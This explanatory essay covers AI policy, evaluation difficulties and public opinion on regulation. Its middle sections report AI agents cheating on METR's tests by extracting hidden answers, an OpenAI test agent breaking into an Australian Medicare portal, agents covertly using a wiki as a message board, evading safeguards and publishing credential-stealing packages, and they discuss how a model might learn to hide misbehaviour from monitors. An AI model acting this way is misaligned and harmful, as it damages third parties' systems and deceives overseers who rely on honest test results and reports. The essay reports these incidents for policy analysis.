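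The drafters foresaw that the number would go out of date. The Commission can change it without a new Act, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the number can go down as well as up. *The Case for ESM3* argues that the Commission could also use its power to designate smaller models to cover ESM3. The Act has no formula that would adjust the number automatically, so someone has to notice that it is wrong, and then the Commission has to act. That is still much easier than amending the Act. The legislators fixed the purpose in law and left the number for officials to correct, which is roughly what Collingridge would have recommended.

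The EU delayed the oldest part of its AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems, which had been in the draft since 2021. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Commission had justified the delay mainly by saying that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators had added late and in a hurry, started on schedule.

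So the EU's slowness had more to do with committees writing standards than with new AI models. The Omnibus also shows that the EU can move fast when it has to. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it postponed. In those eight months, lawmakers also added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the Act. The ban applies from December 2026.

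### The case for going slowly

The European history can also support the case for legislating slowly. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within a year, it would have had no rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared, and would have needed a second law. The slow negotiation gave the Council and the Parliament time to add those rules to the draft.

A post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument about the United States, calling Congress's apparent slowness on AI "in some ways a feature, not a bug". It says the dozens, if not hundreds, of hearings Congress has held on AI since 2023 have raised awareness and deepened the debate. It also warns against assuming that future models will have the same architecture as today's, which is a good reason not to write the current one into a statute. The Technology Liberation Front post goes further,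 arguing that scholars who call for early control rarely provide a detailed blueprint, and that societies have usually muddled through.

This reply is strongest against detailed rules for harms that nobody has seen yet. But waiting helps only if legislators learn from it and the harm stays small enough to fix later. The number of hearings doesn't measure either. A hearing can deepen a debate, but members can also use their five minutes to repeat views they already held, and the Cato post doesn't measure what they learned.

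The record to late 2026 partly supports the argument. Members of both parties now agree on a few ideas, such as requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, or requiring companies to test for catastrophic dangers and report them. But senators had still published no text for the testing bill by mid-September, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), a report from the AFP news agency. That was more than three years after the hearings began and two months after the Hugging Face attack. Even the Cato post concedes that, because there are so many state bills, Congress must at least decide which questions are federal.

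### Deadlock or ignorance?

Another explanation for Congress's inaction is that its members disagree, and that more knowledge would do little to change that. The Mercatus Center's *An AI Paradigm Shift*, a guide for policymakers from about 2023, calls knowledge necessary but not sufficient for good governance. It points out that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs understand AI better than lawmakers do but haven't agreed on how to govern it either.

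Congress has plenty of proposals for governing AI, which suggests that ignorance is not the main obstacle. In September 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. But no single bill had a majority behind it or a president who would sign it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation. The parties were also split internally. eNCA reported that Speaker Johnson warned against an emergency session, while Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a fellow Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, wanted to pause the development of advanced systems, while others on that side wanted only tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting.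 Responsibility for AI is also scattered across committees that rarely act together.

The House also had only four legislative days left before members went home to campaign. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

Congress has also moved quickly on AI when it agreed. In April 2025 the House passed the Take It Down Act, on intimate images, by 409 votes to 2. Its members probably didn't know much more about AI then than they did a year later. California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025. Nobody has shown that state legislators understand AI better than members of Congress, but in both states one party controlled the legislature and the governor's office.

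These comparisons favour deadlock as the main explanation, but they don't rule out ignorance as a contributing cause. It takes much less technical knowledge to condemn fake intimate images than to decide who should audit a frontier model. The disagreement is also partly factual, as with Johnson's prediction about China, and a better-informed Congress might disagree less on such questions. Members who can't judge a bill for themselves probably also follow their party's leaders more closely, which would make a deadlock harder to break.

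The elections of 3 November 2026 changed the politics of AI far more than they changed what anyone knew about it. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Six days after the election, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers against the costs of data centres. The bill still faced amendments and a final vote, but the majority was large for a chamber that had seemed unable to agree on anything about AI.

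In *AI After The Midterms* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker expects the new Congress to investigate and delay, but not to change AI policy without the president's signature. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats need four Republican votes there. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

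Democrats would first have to agree among themselves. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists differences over licensing, liability and taxation, with proposals ranging from federal technical standards to bank-style charters for AI companies. Democrats also haven't settled who should write the bill. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. In the meantime, Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the companies have no legal duty to comply.

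President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, about 25 months after the election results settled. That is slightly longer than the imaginary law took to pass. In that time, METR's horizon would grow more than elevenfold at the slower pace and more than 64-fold at the faster one, even if every member of Congress spent the whole period studying AI. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, and Democrats took full control of six more of them in November.

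## Why is a frontier model hard to assess from outside?

A lawmaker who spent those months studying AI would soon come across two scores for the same model that seem to contradict each other but are both correct. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got 62.7% in one set-up of a test called ARC-AGI-3 and 99.9% in another, on the same day.

### One test, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. A model gets a series of simple turn-based games with no instructions, and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

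A model needs software called a harness to play. The harness shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember between turns. ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

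The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean everything testers do to bring out a model's ability, including the prompts, tools, time and computing budget they give it. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. For a legislator who wants to know which company is ahead, Astra's score of 62.7% is the right figure, because rival models face the same conditions. If she wants to know what customers might get out of Astra with good software around it, 99.9% is closer. Neither score shows how Astra would do at a messy real-world job, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.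 ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

Comparing two models' scores is misleading when the models were tested in different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that people widely compared this with the 7.8% an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own coverage had done the same. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous increase.

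### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026), the non-profit that measures time horizons, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column gives the range that is statistically compatible with each result.

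| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The 11.3 hours is the best guide to how much work Sol will do within the rules. It may understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats at a task might also have been able to do it without cheating. The 270 hours measures how well Sol can get a pass by any means. That figure would badly mislead someone buying working software, but an official who worries about AI agents getting round security should probably take the cheating very seriously. A legislator can learn almost nothing from the 71 hours, because leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. The top of the interval around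 it is more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the hours don't show how long the model can keep running.

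The choice of scoring rule even changes how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Suppose a bill placed extra duties on any model with a horizon above 40 hours. Those duties would apply to Sol under two of the rules, but not under METR's usual one. The drafters would have to write the scoring rule into the bill, and the developer could still dispute which attempts were cheating.

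METR did conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

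METR found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring because Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI reported it, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. So a legislator can't tell from a clean safety report alone whether a model is safer or just better at hiding its misbehaviour.

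### Uneven abilities

GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent example of jagged abilities, where success at a hard task is poor evidence of success at an easy one. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by Sol's low scores. Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, yet it did badly at puzzles that ordinary people can solve. OpenAI then tripled the score by switching on the two memory features that ARC Prize later allowed for Astra. Sol solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's harness, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

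So at least part of Sol's apparent weakness came from the test. An outsider who saw only the low score couldn't have known that, and might have mistaken a gap in Sol's memory for a lack of ability.

Results on one task can still be some evidence about a similar one. METR used Sol's other benchmark scores in this way when its own test broke down. But a regulator who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs a test of that ability, and shouldn't rely on the model's mathematics scores.

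Test results can surprise even the people who design the tests. ARC Prize expected that when AI did finish its games, it would need more moves than people. Instead, it found that once a frontier model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

### Experts disagree, and they get it wrong

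Even experts can underestimate how quickly frontier models will improve, which limits how much they can help a legislator who can't interpret test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events. In late 2025 it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

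The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The example is less dramatic than it sounds because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader commented under the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have been about two.

Other evidence supports the Forecasting Research Institute's conclusion, though. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three more benchmarks. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos before the survey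 closed.

Forecasts of AI progress are not always too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looked back at a different group's predictions for 2025 and found them about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. A forecaster who posted on the blog Planned Obsolescence had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in the same year. The forecasters in the AI Futures group mostly expected very rapid progress, with a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. It isn't surprising that they did better in a year of rapid progress, and they might do worse in a slow one.

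Expert opinion also ranges very widely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the experts' central estimate for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

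Part of that range is each expert's own uncertainty. But in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation across all the panel's questions. One question was what share of US spending on newly approved drugs in 2040 would go to drugs discovered by AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quarter of experts said 50% and the bottom quarter said 10%. A committee that hears from only one expert could therefore get a very different forecast depending on whom it invites.

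Better tests won't necessarily settle arguments about AI's effects. METR (2025) reported significant disagreement over what it would mean for the world if AI did well on tests of AI research. Some people think automating this research would transform the economy, and others doubt it.

### What only the company knows

These difficulties arise even when outsiders have a model to test. Often they don't, because companies run unreleased models internally. Companies also may not disclose what went wrong with those models. The regulated company then knows more about its product than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry. This asymmetry proved expensive for Australia in 2026.

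In an internal test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The non-public data it retrieved included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

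OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there did not notice the email until the following afternoon, and after confirming the problem they rated its impact as "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out on 19 September, 92 days after the break-in.

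OpenAI seems not to have known about the break-in itself for more than half of those 92 days. A law requiring companies to report an incident as soon as they became aware of it would have saved at most 29 days. Saving the rest would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely and the government to pass the warning on faster.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had waited to tell those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He accepted that it should have told them much sooner, and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was using about 7,000 specialised chips and spending over $500,000 a day to search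 its records for more. Few regulators could afford such a search, even if OpenAI gave them the records.

Other disclosures came late too. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about agents that used the site as a message board. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) complained that the company's agents had made a "more sprawling and significant" effort to evade safeguards than it had previously disclosed. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News that Australia was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to find out what was happening (*'Literally terrifying'*).

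Governments can also be secretive. The Services Australia official in charge of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The government later released its review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A backbench member of parliament would have known even less than the minister.

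### Learning about AI from the companies that sell it

AI companies have both the information and the money to present it to lawmakers. Transformer, citing regulatory disclosures, reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the US, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Meta and Google lobby on many issues besides AI, so the combined total includes more than AI lobbying.

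Expertise probably matters more here than money. Congress can't match AI companies' salaries, so many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies with the most at stake. When lawmakers and their staff don't know enough to judge a technical question, they rely on company-sponsored briefings. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, which has many chip experts and a large financial interest in the rules on selling chips.

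A briefing can mislead by leaving out facts, even if every statement in it is true. For example, a company could show a committee Astra's 99.9% and leave out the 62.7%. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says lawmakers need someone who can help them understand "what they're not being told".

The companies have a good case that they are the best-informed source. OpenAI worked out why Sol was doing badly at ARC-AGI-3, and it found a break-in that the Australian government had missed. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would develop its methods with the companies. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concedes that testing frontier models requires access, methods and talent that the government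 doesn't have.

Khan replies that the government could acquire these things and do the testing itself. On this view, developing the tests with the companies closes the gap quickly, but a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whichever party knows the most about the technology. In practice, lawmakers can hardly do without the companies' facts, but they can ask for the ones a company would rather leave out, such as a model's scores in other set-ups.

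### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

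*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the drafters wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so many cyberattacks would fall outside the definition. The European Commission has said it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines don't bind companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

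OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. An internal model was mainly responsible, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, also took part. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a site that distributes software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report that incident and hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach. The German wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into the reporting categories of the EU's code of practice, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

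California's SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. A third category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer has to judge whether it does. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would fall outside the first three categories and might well fall outside the fourth.

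Even when an incident qualifies, the developer has to tell the state little more than the date, why it qualifies and a short description of what happened. The public sees only an annual summary. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but LawAI notes that a company will have less to send if it assesses its risks less thoroughly.

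LawAI wants California to make developers report a cyberattack by a model, or a model's escape from its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. Its proposal would also require developers to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The duty to detect matters most for cases like the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find. The broader reporting duty would produce more reports, and someone in the state government would need the time and skill to read them.

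Companies' published safety reports have a similar weakness. Khan observes that under OpenAI's proposed federal law, a company would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact. An independent auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that companies should also file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator.

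Australia has no such reporting law yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both told its parliament that they would welcome one and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify victims, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November that his government would make reporting mandatory through a bill it plans to introduce in 2027. The recommendation he accepted, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, is only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit.

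## Does using AI change people's views on regulating it?

Lawmakers who don't want to depend on AI companies to understand AI can at least try the products themselves. In the best experiment so far, people who had used ChatGPT for three short tasks were about eight percentage points less likely than a comparison group to want the government to limit AI, though most of them still wanted limits. Critics of the non-users in Congress seem to expect the opposite effect, that using AI would make lawmakers more alarmed, because they worry that non-users can't grasp what it might unleash.

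### Who chooses to use AI

Comparing the views of people who use AI with those of people who don't can't by itself show whether using AI changes people's views on regulating it. People choose whether to use AI, and those who already like the technology are more likely to try it.

A Danish study shows how large this problem can be. In spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers asked people in one region whether the benefits of AI in health care outweigh the risks. In 2024 they asked the same people again, and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT. Of the 5,899 who answered both times, about one in five had used it. In 2022, 62% of these future users had thought the benefits were greater, compared with 35% of everyone else. ChatGPT can't have caused that 27-point gap, but a pollster who surveyed the region only in 2024 could easily have attributed the gap to its use.

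The study surveyed the same people in 2022 and 2024, so it also recorded who changed their minds. Among those who had answered "don't know" in 2022, 29% of the people who went on to try ChatGPT had decided by 2024 that the benefits were greater than the risks, compared with 14% of those who hadn't tried it. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, the odds of this change were about three times as high for users. About half the participants had diabetes because the panel grew out of a diabetes study. Among people who already had an opinion in 2022, those who used ChatGPT were less likely to become unsure, but they didn't clearly shift towards either benefits or risks.

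This is better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't rule out selection. Someone who was unsure about AI in 2022 and curious enough to try ChatGPT a year later might have warmed to AI anyway. When the researchers didn't weight the sample to match the population, users who had been unsure were also more likely than non-users to decide that the risks were greater. ChatGPT may have helped people make up their minds without making them more optimistic. The panel as a whole became more pessimistic, with the share who saw mainly risks doubling to about 7%. The question was also about health care, and someone can welcome AI in hospitals and still want strict rules for the companies that make it.

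Other surveys link AI use to support for AI in some respects and to worry in others. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 survey of AI researchers and the public, members of the public who used generative AI more were more supportive of developing AI that has experiences of its own, and more opposed to banning it. Among the researchers, heavier use was linked to only one such view, support for developers actively trying to build these systems. This suggests that the link between use and enthusiasm is weaker among people who know the field well.

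A survey of company managers found that firms with a lot of AI experience were more likely to oppose regulating AI, but also more likely to say they were concerned about it. Perhaps experience taught the managers about both the benefits and the problems. But a firm that has spent heavily on AI also has a commercial reason to oppose rules that would make it more expensive, whatever its managers have learned.

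American workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at about 20% on average, while those who used generative AI at work put it at 25%. Seeing what AI can do may have made them more worried. Or people whose work AI does well may be the ones who find it worth using, in which case they had good reason to worry before they started.

Researchers often try to account for selection by adjusting for differences between users and non-users. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of how trust and perceived risk relate to Americans' support for slowing AI down, adjusted for gender, politics, race, income, education and how often people encountered AI. But researchers can only adjust for what a survey measured, and few surveys measure how curious people are or how much they enjoy new gadgets.

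### An experiment with ChatGPT

An experiment solves this problem by choosing at random who uses the AI. The two groups then start out alike on average, in curiosity as well as age, so a later difference too big to be luck must come from what the researchers did. The average difference is called the treatment effect.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran the largest such experiment on using a chatbot and wanting regulation. In July 2023 YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age British adults for them, all of whom had a ChatGPT account. The researchers encouraged 504 of these people to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it:

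- improving a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work
- judging which of two texts, for and against a universal basic income, was more persuasive
- answering three questions about a difficult passage, adapted from an American law school entrance test

The whole survey took a typical participant 28 minutes, and the top 10% of each group earned a bonus. Right after the tasks, everyone answered questions about their job, AI and social policy.

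The researchers had registered their predictions in advance. They expected that people who saw what ChatGPT could do would worry more about their jobs and think worse of AI. This is what they found, with 95% confidence intervals that follow from their standard errors:

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 | +3 to +15 |
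| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 | +1 to +14 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 | −14 to −2 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 | −16 to −4 |
| AI or other technology will probably replace my job | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 | −7 to +2 |
| I will probably lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 | −3 to +4 |

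So people who used ChatGPT thought better of AI, and they were no more worried about their jobs. (The article's text gives slightly lower ranges than its own table, 5 to 8 points for the benefits and 7 to 10 for the threat and the limits.)

The result on government limits is fairly robust. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about six times in a thousand. The study had ten main outcomes, so a chance result on at least one of them is more likely than that, but answers to all four questions about AI in general moved in the same direction. The drop was 8.8 points when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and income, and 7.9 points when they left out people who already used ChatGPT at least weekly.

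The average drop of 8.3 points may even understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because some people ignored their instructions and the table compares the groups as the researchers assigned them. If a fifth of the people assigned to use ChatGPT didn't, the drop among those who did would be about 10 points. The researchers also argue that complete novices would react more strongly, since everyone in their comparison group had at least signed up for ChatGPT. That is less certain, because some people without an account had avoided ChatGPT on purpose and might have reacted quite differently.

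### Fewer limits on AI, more help for workers

ChatGPT users agreed more strongly that the government should make sure everyone can get training to upgrade their skills, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, so they didn't simply become keener on leaving things to the market. Their support for unemployment benefits and a job guarantee also rose slightly, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

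Haslberger and colleagues think that people came away expecting to benefit from AI themselves but worrying about others who might not. This would explain why they wanted more training without being more afraid for their own jobs. But the researchers came to this explanation only after their original predictions had failed, and it doesn't fit well with what participants wrote at the end of the study about what matters most in dealing with AI's effects on jobs. ChatGPT users wrote slightly less than the others about retraining and income support, and slightly more about what AI can't do. This comparison excludes 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group that had just used it.

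A simpler possible explanation for the shift on social policy is that ChatGPT's answers persuaded people. Both groups read arguments for and against a basic income, but one group could also ask ChatGPT to assess them. If its answers favoured the case for a basic income, they might have changed people's views on welfare without teaching them anything about AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of learning about AI.

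Another result suggests that the answers partly reflect a passing mood. ChatGPT users also placed themselves a third of a point further left on a political scale from 0 to 10, and getting a chatbot's help with an email doesn't usually change someone's political outlook. The researchers suspect that participants who had just supported more government training felt they should describe themselves as more left-wing to be consistent.

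The published article claims less about politics than the 2024 draft, whose abstract said that users supported progressive social policy and moved to the left. The published abstract, by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) in the Journal of European Public Policy, says only that exposure to AI strengthens support for "activating" policies, which help people adapt, such as training. The article still finds that the ChatGPT group was less likely to want the government to restrict AI, according to the University of St.Gallen's summary, *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025).

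### Other experiments with chatbots

A smaller experiment found that using a chatbot changed people's views of that chatbot more than their views of AI in general (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*). In April 2023, some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. These people became less afraid of the chatbot, enjoyed it more, and viewed its abilities more critically and realistically. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Their hopes for what AI could do for society didn't change.

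This seems to conflict with the British result, where even the fear that AI threatens humanity fell by ten points. The difference may be partly due to sample size. If Schmidt and colleagues split their 220 people evenly, and about half of each group agreed with a statement, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, so they could easily have missed an effect of eight or ten points. What people do with the AI may also matter. In Britain they used it for work, and the great majority found it useful, whereas a short chat gives people less reason to think that AI will benefit them.

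Spending more time with a chatbot doesn't necessarily change people's views more. In another experiment, 52 people had friendly conversations with a chatbot for five days, with journaling as the comparison. They came to see the technology as more empathetic and more alive, but their general attitudes to AI didn't change. With so few people, though, the experiment could have detected only quite a large change.

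### Working for an algorithm

People also experience AI when a computer makes a decision about them. In February 2023, researchers tested whether this affects people's views on policy. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Most said they opposed using algorithms instead of officials for decisions such as where to send police patrols and who should get parole or food stamps.

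The researchers then offered them one of two further jobs, a dull one for $1 and a better one for $3 that supposedly suited people who could see the bigger picture. The two jobs were identical, and the researchers assigned them at random. Three days later, each worker found out which job they had got. Some were told that an algorithm had chosen them for it, and others that a member of staff had. Everyone read eight comments by experts and rated their tone. Some got comments that were mostly positive about AI, some got mostly negative ones, and the rest got comments about fashion.

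Four to seven days after the job, the workers received a survey that repeated the policy questions and appeared to come from a different employer. Of the 2,375 people the researchers had invited to do the extra job, 1,502 completed it.

Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on whether workers wanted algorithms used in government, such as for parole or police patrols. It made no difference whether the algorithm had given them the good job or the bad one. Most had noticed the algorithm, since 73% of those with the algorithmic boss remembered it correctly. Workers with the algorithmic boss were also less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work.

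Being managed by an algorithm is very different from using a chatbot. These workers couldn't ask the algorithm anything, give it instructions or check its work. They saw only a message containing its decision. Someone who uses ChatGPT to fix an email sees it succeed or fail at a task they understand. The workers' experience was closer to that of a person whose bank uses a computer to reject their loan application. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time.

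The researchers also asked a different question, which was whether the government should use algorithms, whereas the British researchers asked whether it should limit them. Someone might think AI is safe enough to sell without a licence but should never decide who goes to prison. So the null result doesn't contradict the British experiment, but it does suggest that personal experience affects people's views on a policy only when they can see how the two are connected.

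### Reading about AI

The comments in the second job did change the workers' views. Reading mostly positive comments moved opinion about 0.04 points towards using algorithms, compared with at most 0.01 points for having an algorithmic boss on the same index, and the effect was still there days later. The change was small overall but larger on some questions. Workers who had read positive comments were 12 points more likely than those who had read about fashion to say an algorithm should decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read negative comments were 8 points less likely. Views on parole hardly changed.

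The comments also influenced workers who initially disagreed with them. Workers sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading about its advantages, and those who favoured it became less favourable after reading about its risks.

Reading about harm can also make people want much tougher rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports two experiments in which people who read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters were significantly more likely than other participants to support a complete stop to AI development. Even without this information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in one of the experiments supported a ban.

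Information doesn't always have this effect. Haslberger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in Spain in which people who learned about the risks of technology became more supportive of slowing it down. They also describe a series of studies in which learning about automation changed people's beliefs about it but not the policies they wanted.

The contrast with the ChatGPT experiment makes sense if people react to the specific evidence they see. Half an hour of editing emails with AI gives them plenty of evidence that it is useful, but almost none about cyberattacks, election fraud or an agent that escapes its developer's control. An article about deepfakes shows them a danger of AI but little of its usefulness. A lawmaker who becomes more relaxed after trying a chatbot, or more frightened after reading about AI, may have seen an unrepresentative sample of the evidence.

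### From ChatGPT users to lawmakers

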